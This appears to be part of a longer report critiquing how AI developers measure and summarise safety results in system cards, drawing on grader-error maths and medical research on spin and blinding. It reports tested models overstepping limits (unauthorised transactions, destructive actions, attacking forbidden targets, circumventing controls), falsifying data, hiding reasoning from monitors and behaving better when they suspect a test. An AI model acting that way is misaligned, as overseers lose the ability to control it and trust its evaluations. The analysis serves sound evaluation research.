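Publishing on release day also puts time pressure on outside testers. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo cited both this short period and Astra's awareness of the tests as reasons to doubt that the low rates of misbehaviour meant much. When the card came out, AISI was still running follow-up experiments on whether Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected its behaviour.

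## Graders, test conditions and real use

Even if a developer published every result, each failure rate would still depend on the grader. Graders miss some failures and wrongly flag some good answers, and these mistakes often don't cancel out when the same grader scores both models.

### How grader errors change a comparison

Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the developer will observe

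observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for attack success rates, but the formula applies to any test that a response either passes or fails.

Suppose a new model lowers the true failure rate from 2% to 1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers.

| | Old model | New model | Relative reduction |
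|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| Failures the grader catches | 1.80% | 0.90% | 50% |
| Good answers it wrongly flags | 2.94% | 2.97% | n/a |
| Observed failure rate | 4.74% | 3.87% | 18% |

The missed failures don't affect the relative reduction, because they shrink both rates in the same proportion. The wrong flags distort it by adding almost three points to each rate. As a result, most of the failures the developer counts are grader errors, and a halving of the true failure rate looks like a fall of 18%.

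A grader that misses more of the new model's failures than the old model's can make safety appear to improve when it has not. Suppose both models fail 10% of the time and the grader never flags a good answer, but it catches 90% of the old model's failures and only 60% of the new one's. The observed failure rate falls from 9% to 6%, an apparent reduction of 33%, although the true rate is unchanged. This could happen if the new model's failures were subtler, such as harmful details inside a polite and heavily qualified reply. It could also happen if the developer used a similar grader in training, because the model would then learn to produce whatever that grader passes, including the failures it misses.

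A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look safer than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% for each of two systems, and the grader correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader's mistakes are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

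The choice of grader can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based grader put the attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A grader built on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%.

The monitor in OpenAI's coding simulation may also make more errors on one model than the other. OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging each model's written reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour and 70% of Astra's, the true reduction would be 40% instead of 53%. There would be no true reduction only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's severe misbehaviour as of Sol's. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI also finds that many highly destructive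 actions would be detectable without the model's reasoning. If instead 16 of each model's severe flags were mistakes, the true reduction would be larger, at 68%. OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's error rates for either model in its account of the simulation.

A developer that knows those rates can correct for them with

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the first example, (4.74% − 3%) ÷ 87% recovers the true 2%. But when failures are rare, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If the developer had measured f as 4% instead of 3%, it would have calculated 0.9%. A safer method is to have people read every response the grader flagged, from both models, plus a random sample of those it passed.

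### Whether two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are flawed even before any responses are graded. The two rates must describe comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The researchers found a published jailbreak study that did the equivalent of comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. The study reported that its own method succeeded on 89% of prompts and a rival on 31%, but its own method had 392 attempts per prompt and needed only one to succeed, while the rival had a single attempt.

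They then tried the simplest possible attack on Llama 2 7B, an old open model: asking the same harmful question 50 times with the randomness turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. (The graders were different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

The prompts can also be invalid. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Researchers who reviewed its ten prompts about political activities judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous on this test, and a later model that refused them would look like an improvement.

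### How well automated graders agree with people

Recent studies mostly find that automated safety graders agree with people about nine times in ten. They agreed on 93.8% of 225 responses in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) and 93% of 200 in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). People also disagree among themselves. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model graders agreed with three human annotators on 80 samples at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

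Agreement percentages like these are less reassuring when failures are rare. If 2% of responses are failures, a grader that passed everything would agree with a perfect judge 98% of the time. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) shows how much percent agreement and kappa can differ. Two graders from different companies judged whether the model had given harmful help in 250 responses. They agreed on 95.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. One grader flagged 21 responses and the other 19, but these figures imply that only 14 of the 26 flagged responses were flagged by both. A human annotator and the study's main grader agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses.

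The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as their number, but few studies publish enough to show it. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio models refuse harmful requests, is an exception. Its grader's labels differed from human labels on 46 of 500 responses, and 43 of those were responses that people considered safe. The grader caught 98% of the unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. At those error rates, halving the true failure rate from 2% to 1% would appear as a relative reduction of about 5%.

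In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the grader made the opposite error, missing harmful answers more often than it flagged harmless ones. Both papers conclude that their improvements are, if anything, understated. That holds only if the grader makes the same mistakes on the model before and after the change. *SARSteer* makes models refuse more, and a grader is less likely to wrongly flag a short refusal than a long, harmless answer about an alarming subject, so its grader's errors could have exaggerated the improvement.

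Some subjects are harder to grade. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether a model acting as a counsellor had been harmful. The automated grader agreed with them on 78% to 87% of responses, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

The worst results come from deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with human labels on 6,642 responses from open models and found that, on average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. On plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, one grader's accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model wrote the responses. Combining graders did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. On one model, the attack that seemed most successful was the least successful after correction for false alarms.

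These figures describe hard cases, because the researchers labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful. That left out the many plain refusals that almost any grader would get right. The models were also small by current standards. The study therefore doesn't show that graders are useless on a typical safety test, but it does show that high agreement on ordinary responses is weak evidence of how well the same grader will do on jailbreaks or on a different model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing models report the grader's performance on each one separately.

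### What happens when assessors know the treatment

Medical researchers have measured unequal grading by human assessors. In a blinded assessment, the person judging a patient's outcome does not know which treatment the patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Most of these outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

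Unblinded assessors found 18% fewer treatment failures than blinded ones in the control groups and 35% fewer in the groups on the new treatment. This difference made the new treatments look better than they were. A grader that catches fewer of a new model's failures would likewise make that model look better than it is. On average, unblinded assessment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%) and the relative risk by 22%.

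In the trials with data, the two kinds of assessor nevertheless agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A few errors can cause this much bias if they mostly favour one side.

Later estimates are smaller. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three reviews that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials and found an average exaggeration of 14%. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020) compared trials with blinded assessors to trials without them and found no average difference, though it still recommends blinding. Comparisons within a trial are more convincing because separate trials can differ in many other ways. The bias is probably real for outcomes that need judgement, but 36% may be too high an estimate.

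Automated grading can still favour the new model, because the people who write and revise the grader's instructions may want that model to do well. If a team reads the new model's flagged responses, decides that some flags are unfair and changes the grading rules, its assessment is unblinded. Some studies also find that models grade their own output more favourably. Developers can reduce both problems with little effort by hiding which model wrote each response and settling the rules before scoring the new model, although a model's writing style may still identify it.

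### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will fail less often in the tests reported in its system card than in real use. If a newer model recognises tests more often than its predecessor, that may explain part of its apparent improvement. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concludes that models now behave differently in tests than in deployment.

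In the coding simulation, OpenAI found signs of awareness in the written reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's trajectories (the records of what a model did on each task) and 2.8% of Sol's. When it excluded every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

A rough calculation supports OpenAI here. Astra showed awareness of being tested in about 5,200 trajectories and received 39 fewer severe flags than Sol. That awareness would account for the whole difference only if it had prevented severe misbehaviour in 0.75% of those trajectories, which is more than five times Sol's overall rate.

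But OpenAI could exclude only the trajectories in which a model wrote that it might be in a test, and Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does. Researchers can also look for this awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which altering that activity made a model behave more as it would in deployment. A test of that kind on Astra would be stronger evidence than excluding trajectories.

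OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of trajectories, one from real work and one simulated, and asked it to identify the real one. Sol chose Astra's simulated trajectory 42.6% of the time. The rate would be about 50% if the simulation were perfect, but also if Sol were a poor judge, and OpenAI does not report how good Sol is at this task. In the original traffic, 0.76% of trajectories showed awareness, about a thirteenth of Astra's rate in the simulation. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because several models had produced the original traffic.

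Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's test only because it had worked out that they weren't real, the 12% rate overstates the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

The problem was much larger in Apollo Research's tests than in the coding simulation. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. This is one reason Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. The same doubt applies to Apollo's most striking result, that Astra falsified data far less often than Sol. Apollo could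 not see Sol's reasoning, so nobody can tell from these results whether Astra was more honest or just more suspicious.

Other evaluators have had the same difficulty. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Sensitive conversations, measured three ways

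The most direct check on a test is what happens in real use. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results from production traffic, clinicians and automated tests.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
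|---|---|---|---|
| Production estimate: fall in inadequate responses | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test: responses that met the standard | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| The same test as a fall in failures | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

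All three methods showed an improvement in all three areas, which is good evidence that the model got better. The size of the improvement differs by method, and the headline uses only the production estimates.

Those estimates compare the updated model with the August version of GPT-5. The post does not give a production failure rate for either version or explain how OpenAI graded the responses. About 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the August model had responded inadequately to 20% of them, a 65% reduction would mean 65 fewer inadequate responses per million messages. At 2%, it would mean six or seven fewer. The self-harm estimate also includes the effect of new product safeguards, so it does not measure the model alone.

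OpenAI defines a response as inadequate if it does "not fully comply with desired behavior". This could cover both a reply that encourages a delusion and one that merely omits a recommended step, so a 65% fall in inadequate responses doesn't show whether the dangerous ones fell by as much.

Finding these conversations is also a grading problem. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds them all but also wrongly flags 0.01% of other messages, about half of its flags will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms and that its prevalence estimates may change materially.

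The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with the August GPT-5, so their results aren't a check on the 65% figure. They rated more than 1,800 responses to challenging conversations. Pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of ratings, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each response.

Disagreement between clinicians could by itself explain much of the gap between their figures and the production estimates. Suppose each clinician misjudges 14% of both good and bad responses, which would produce about 76% agreement. If the true rate of bad responses fell from 30% to 10.5%, a reduction of 65%, their ratings would show a reduction of only 39%. The 30% baseline is invented, so this example shows only that the two results could be consistent.

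The largest improvements on the automated tests were for psychosis and emotional reliance. Both tests belong to the Production Benchmarks, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so their prompts tend to favour the newer model. The addendum also reports pass rates on two self-harm tests, which rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%. Failures fell by 47% and 44%, less than the 61% the post implies. The post and the addendum came out on the same day, and neither explains the difference.

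### When a better score is not a better outcome

All three measurements recorded whether responses met OpenAI's standard, on the reasonable assumption that better responses help people in distress. They did not record what happened to the users. In medicine, a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about is called a surrogate outcome, such as cholesterol for heart attacks or tumour size for survival.

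The best-known warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. CAST tested whether suppressing the extra beats, a surrogate for the risk of death, saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), more than double the rate on placebo (26 of 743, or 3.5%).

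A safety score can also fail as a surrogate because it measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on general benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Several safety scores, including those from a popular test of truthfulness, rose closely with capability. A developer could therefore "safetywash" an ordinary gain in capability by presenting it as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on one test, however, because it counts knowledge useful for building weapons as unsafe.

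Those correlations describe the models and tests of 2024. When scores on a safety test correlate with capability, the developer can't credit its safety work with the whole improvement. The gain still has value, since a model that gives fewer false answers is better for users whatever the cause.

OpenAI has since tested more directly whether its scores predict real use. It replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model before release, then compared the predicted failure rates with those seen after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 92% of the kinds of failure whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

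This is a serious problem for the tables of hard prompts in system cards, because a model may do better on them while the same kind of failure becomes more common among users. The evidence is still limited. After large changes, the simulation estimated the real rate more closely than challenging prompts did in all four cases the researchers could compare, and more closely than assuming the old rate did in eight of 11. They also describe agents that use tools as the hardest case, because a realistic simulation has to reproduce files, networks and the results of earlier actions. The coding simulation behind OpenAI's claim about Astra involves such agents.

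## Wording of results in summaries and announcements

A developer can test a model carefully, publish every result, and still give readers the wrong impression in the summary. Medical researchers call this spin. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) provides a widely used definition of spin as any reporting strategy, whatever the motive, that highlights a treatment's benefits although the main result was not statistically significant, or that distracts readers from that result. Because the definition ignores motive, readers can apply it by comparing the summary with the reported results, without having to guess the writer's intent.

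### How common spin is in trial reports

Boutron and colleagues looked at 616 reports of trials published in December 2006 and selected 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome that was not statistically significant. They found spin in 18% of the titles and 58% of the abstracts' conclusions (95% confidence interval 46% to 70%). In the main text, spin was more common in the discussions (43%) and conclusions (50%), where researchers interpreted their results, than in the results sections (29%).

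*“Spin” in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) lists the strategies in Boutron's classification of spin. In a results section, researchers may emphasize a secondary outcome, a subgroup, or an improvement within one group without comparing it to the other group. In a conclusion, they may say that two treatments are equivalent because the trial found no significant difference, or rule out a side effect for the same reason. They may also claim that the treatment works without mentioning the main result, or mention it but still stress the benefits. Lockyer and colleagues found at least one of these strategies in 20 of 28 wound-care trials.

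Papers in leading journals can still contain spin. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) found it in 57% of the abstracts of 93 heart trials from six such journals.

In a study of trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*) found spin in 14 of 22 trials (64%) with a nonsignificant main result, which is no better than the older figures. The overall rate was much lower, at 25 of 71 trials (35%), because the sample included trials with a significant main result, of which 9 of 46 had spin. The most common form was optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging".

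Commercial funding does not explain the spin in the myeloma trials. Spin was less common in trials with industry money (14 of 54) than in those with only nonprofit funding (8 of 12). One likely reason is that industry trials more often met their main goal. Funding was not a significant predictor once Singstock and colleagues adjusted for that and other differences. In the wound-care trials, spin was more common with industry funding, but the numbers were very small.

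### How spin affects readers and news coverage

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin changes readers' judgement. They gave 300 clinicians an abstract from a cancer trial with a nonsignificant main result. Half read the original, which contained spin, and half read a version without it. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (interval 0.07 to 1.35).

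The effect is modest, and the interval almost reaches zero. But the participants were experienced readers of research, including people who write trial reports and people who review grant applications. They rated the trials with spin as less rigorous but still had a better opinion of the treatment.

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) found a larger effect in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*. Patients and caregivers read news stories about drug studies with or without spin, and spin changed how beneficial they thought the treatment was by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

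*Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) looked for spin in 70 press releases about trials, the journal articles behind them, and news stories about 41 of the trials. It found spin in 40% of the articles' abstract conclusions, 47% of the press releases and 51% of the news stories.

Most of the spin in the press releases was already in the abstracts. When an abstract had spin, the press release also had it in 26 of 28 cases, compared with 7 of 42 when the abstract had none. Whether a press officer had written the release made almost no difference to how often it contained spin (48% against 47%). Assessors who read the full articles judged the treatment beneficial in 38 of the 70 trials, while those who read only the press releases did so in 55.

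The opening summary of a system card does the job of an abstract, so it is probably the most important place to look for spin. OpenAI, for example, published the opening section of its GPT-6 Astra card almost word for word as a separate web page. But the card has a sentence on alignment, missing from the web page, that refers readers to the limitations evaluation awareness creates.

### Forms of spin in release documents

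The medical classification needs some changes to apply to AI. A trial usually has a primary outcome, so a reader knows which result the conclusion should reflect. A system card rarely names one, so the reader has to compare the summary with all the results on the same subject.

| In a trial report | In a release document |
|---|---|
| Claiming success despite a nonsignificant main result | Summarising mixed results as an improvement |
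| Emphasising a secondary outcome or subgroup | Emphasising the test or configuration with the largest gain |
| Claiming equivalence because a difference was not significant | Calling models "comparable" or "on par" without ruling out an important decline |
| Using optimistic language | Choosing adjectives that make declines sound small or gains sound large |
| Claiming a cause that the study could not establish | Crediting a training method without testing its separate effect |

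The last row draws on research into studies without random assignment, where other differences between patients may explain the result. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* found unjustified causal language, the most common form of spin in its sample, in 68 of 128 abstracts (53%). Comparing a new model with its predecessor has the same weakness, because developers usually change many things at once.

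Readers can check some descriptions of results against figures in the same document, but others are impossible to check. For example, Google used the phrase "regressed slightly" to describe a change without publishing a baseline rate.

### OpenAI's overview and its system card

OpenAI uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times in the Astra overview, on subjects including jailbreak resistance and computing costs. In a document about test results, readers may take the word to mean that a change is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI uses it that way later in the card, when it describes a regression in handling hateful content as "not statistically significant". In the overview the word seems to mean "large", but OpenAI indicates the size of only one measured change there, the "roughly half as many flags" in the coding simulation, and gives no confidence intervals.

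Strong wording is sometimes justified. On Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, the attack success rate fell by more than two-thirds, so "significantly more robust" is a fair description. The claim that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently also matches the card, where OpenAI reports improvements in all six categories of its tests for users under 18.

The wording is less consistent for declines than for improvements. In the body of the card, OpenAI describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and writes that Astra is "significantly more able" to control its written reasoning. In the overview, monitorability "has decreased" and Astra is "more capable" of controlling its reasoning. The overview drops the intensifiers for these two declines but keeps them for the improvements. However, OpenAI gives the decline in monitorability its own numbered point, discusses it at greater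 length than any improvement, and warns that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

The statement that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol is broader than the evidence for it. Most of the alignment tests favour Astra, but the overview omits two qualifications that OpenAI makes in the body of the card. OpenAI writes there only that the tests provide "some evidence" that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It also warns that the coding simulation is more useful as a signal about internal risk than as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

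OpenAI also writes that Astra is "significantly less likely" than Sol to take misaligned actions in workplace tests. Its four examples are unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls. These are some of the card's results, as percentages of tasks, with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
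|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The overall claim is correct in both configurations. But if "data loss" refers to destructive actions, the test showed no improvement under the default policy, because neither model took any. Circumvention was so rare that the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also leaves out the largest improvement under the default policy, which was in unauthorised communication, so its choice of examples looks careless rather than slanted.

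OpenAI attributes Astra's resistance to jailbreaks partly to its training. In the overview, it introduces the improvement with the phrase "incorporating new robustness safety training techniques". In the card, it first writes that "we believe" the results reflect this training, then states without that hedge that the training helped make Astra its most robust model.

The new training techniques plausibly made Astra more resistant to attacks than Sol, since that was their aim. But Astra also differs from Sol in its pre-training data and general ability, and comparing the two can't separate these causes. Whatever produced Astra's resistance, its results on attacks that OpenAI kept out of training show that it extends to unfamiliar prompts. To measure the effect of the new techniques, OpenAI would need to train two models that differ only in whether they use them, which it could do more cheaply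 with smaller models.

### Anthropic's summary and its tables

Anthropic opens the harmlessness paragraph of its Claude Fable 5.1 summary by acknowledging that results were "mixed" compared with Claude Mythos 5. The tables support this, showing that the model refused fewer acceptable requests but gave more harmful responses. The summary also omits some improvements. The model's score for treating opposing political views even-handedly rose from 94.9% to 98.3% without a system prompt, and refusals of political requests fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

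The summary is less precise about the size of the decline. Anthropic writes that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. Without a system prompt, its failure rate was 83% higher than that of Mythos 5, though the increase was only 2.4 percentage points. The summary gives neither figure. The only failure rate it includes is a reassuring one, "fewer than 0.01%", for cases in which the model worked around safety controls during internal use.

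Anthropic could defend "somewhat" by arguing that many of the extra failures were mild. Most of the gap with Claude Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one example, the model declined to name a dose for injection but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. Readers who see only "somewhat" can't tell whether it refers to the number of failures or to how serious they were.

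In the summary, Anthropic writes that in long conversations the model performed "about as well as Mythos 5, with some differences". In the body, it reports that the model did worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons, and violent extremism. "Some differences" is a vague, mild description of declines in three serious areas, although Anthropic also says that the system prompt on claude.ai helped to close the gaps.

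The word "comparably" is a clearer problem in the section on eating disorders, where Anthropic writes that the new model performed comparably to Mythos 5 on single requests. Without a system prompt, the share of harmless responses fell from 97.88% (± 0.66) to 95.69% (± 0.96), so the failure rate doubled from 2.1% to 4.3%. If these are 95% margins, the interval for the decline is about 1.0 to 3.4 points, and chance is unlikely to explain it. A decline of two points may be too small to matter in practice, but Anthropic would need to say what size of decline it considers important. On claude.ai, the difference from Fable 5 was within the margin of error, so "comparably" is easier to defend there.

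Anthropic gives better support for its main causal claim, that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. It tested the same model with and without the prompt, and failures fell from 5.33% without it to 0.47% with it. The test rules out a change in the model as the cause of the drop, but it doesn't separate the effect of the safety instructions from that of the rest of the prompt.

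Elsewhere, Anthropic states bad news first and without softening it. Near the start of the summary, it says it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Later it writes that the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

### A launch post and its system card

Companies have less room for qualifications in launch posts than in system cards, and more reason to leave them out. OpenAI opens its Astra post by calling Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model. Only one of the six rows in the post's alignment table includes models from another company. On that row's test of computer use, Astra had the lowest rate of misaligned outcomes (2.4%), followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (9.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (11.5%). The table has no results for Google's models.

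The evidence therefore shows that Astra did best of five models on one of OpenAI's own tests. Later in the post, OpenAI says almost exactly this, writing that Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes than the other frontier models it tested. The word "intelligent" has a similar problem. Astra leads on many of the post's benchmarks, but it scores 61.2 on a general index of intelligence in the same post, below Fable 5.1's 65.7.

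The same computer-use test shows how a true statement can emphasise the larger gain. Without extra protections, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra, a relative reduction of 89%. With Auto-review, the second model that blocks unsafe commands, the rate fell from 4.3% to 1.8%, a reduction of 58%. OpenAI writes in the text that default security measures "yielded even stronger performance". This is true of Astra, but the measures helped Sol far more, so customers who use them gain less by upgrading. Both pairs of rates are in the table at the end of the post.

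On two other tests, the post is less flattering to Astra than the card, so the company did not always choose the most impressive number. Sol attacks the forbidden target in the hacking exercise 48% of the time in the post and 55.4% in the card. The card's figure is for maximum reasoning effort, whereas the post appears to use each model's best score at any effort. The post's table gives Sol a rate of 0.29% for attempts to get around Auto-review. This seems to be the card's narrower measure, which counts only cases where Sol exploited gaps in the setup, rather than the 5% that includes repeated requests.

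OpenAI reports the decline in monitorability near the end of the post, after the sections on computer use, professional work, coding, science and cybersecurity. There it attributes the finding to tests that "explicitly asked" Astra to evade monitoring. In the card's overview, it writes that the findings are "largely" based on such tests. In the card's section on monitorability, it also reports a decline on its standard tests and describes an evaluation in which merely telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its written reasoning. Someone who read only the post would reasonably conclude that the problem arises only when Astra is asked to evade monitoring.

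News coverage added its own emphasis to the company's. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) attributed the phrase about intelligence and alignment to OpenAI, and its headline added that the model "admits it is better at hiding". The headline exaggerates the risk, since OpenAI, not Astra, made the disclosure, and the evidence came largely from tests that encouraged evasion. Yavchitz and colleagues also found a few press releases that made a treatment seem less beneficial than the full article did, but far more that made it seem more beneficial.

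Posts and cards can also come to report different results after release. The post gives Astra's score on HealthBench Professional as 63.4%, but the corrected card gives 64.7%. The post's figure is presumably from before the correction, which would mean the correction raised the score.

### How well readers agree about spin

Deciding whether "somewhat" or "comparable" misleads requires judgement, and two careful readers may disagree. The medical studies measured agreement between readers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Two readers in Yavchitz and colleagues' study had an average kappa of 0.56. Agreement was higher in the studies of heart trials (0.64 to 0.79) and wound-care trials (0.62 to 0.76). In all three studies, the readers settled disagreements by discussion, sometimes with the help of a third person.

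These values are good enough to show that spin is common, but not to settle every borderline sentence. Agreement on system cards might well be lower, because readers would have no primary outcome to check the summary against. Rates of spin also vary widely with the field and the definition. The rate was 35% in myeloma trials, while *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) reports 97%.

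Hand-picked examples from two companies don't show how common spin is across the industry or which company uses it more. None of these medical studies covered system cards, and Samadi's comparison of eight AI release documents is too small to give a reliable rate. A systematic count would need a written definition of each form of spin and at least two readers who judged each summary independently. It would also need to record summaries that matched their tables or understated an improvement.

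## What reporting reforms changed in medicine

For thirty years, journal editors, lawmakers and outside researchers have tried to fix these faults in medicine with checklists, public registration of trials, independent checks on published articles, and a legal duty to publish results. Trial reports have improved, but spin and outcome switching are still common, and even the legal duty has had limited effect where nobody enforced it.

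### Checklists

The CONSORT guideline covers what researchers should report about a randomised trial, not how they should run it. Two proposals from 1994 led to the first version in 1996, and its developers published revisions in 2001, 2010 and 2025.

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CONSORT group agreed on the latest version of its checklist. The group first searched the medical literature for criticisms of the old checklist and for evidence on which omissions matter. It then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants rated possible changes over several rounds. The first round had 317 participants and the third had 290. Most were statisticians or other specialists in research methods; 47 were journal editors and 17 represented patients. Thirty invited experts then discussed the results for two days, using anonymous polls where they disagreed,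 and a smaller group settled the wording. The work took more than five years.

The new CONSORT checklist has 30 items. Researchers now have to say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, how they assessed harms, and how they actually gave both the new treatment and the comparison treatment. They can change an outcome after the trial begins, but they have to report and explain important changes, including any outcomes or analyses they had not pre-specified.

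The best evidence on whether the CONSORT checklist works is a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, which covered 16,604 trials. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012; not the Turner who studied antidepressants) summarises the review. The main analysis compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, using 27 measures of completeness. Endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, and the difference was statistically significant at the 1% level on five of those.

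The largest of these differences was in allocation concealment, which means preventing the doctors who recruit patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%). They were also about 60% more likely to explain how they had generated the random sequence and chosen the sample size. Descriptions of the treatments were no better. The article's text gives only ratios for these results, not the underlying rates.

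None of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT. Journals that chose to endorse it may have had more careful editors, so the checklist may explain only part of the improvement. Three of the review's five authors disclosed that they also led the CONSORT group.

However, the review probably understates what a checklist could do. The reviewers counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, and they couldn't find out whether editors checked that authors had followed it. They concluded that reporting was still inadequate and that journals were not sending authors a clear message.

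### Registration

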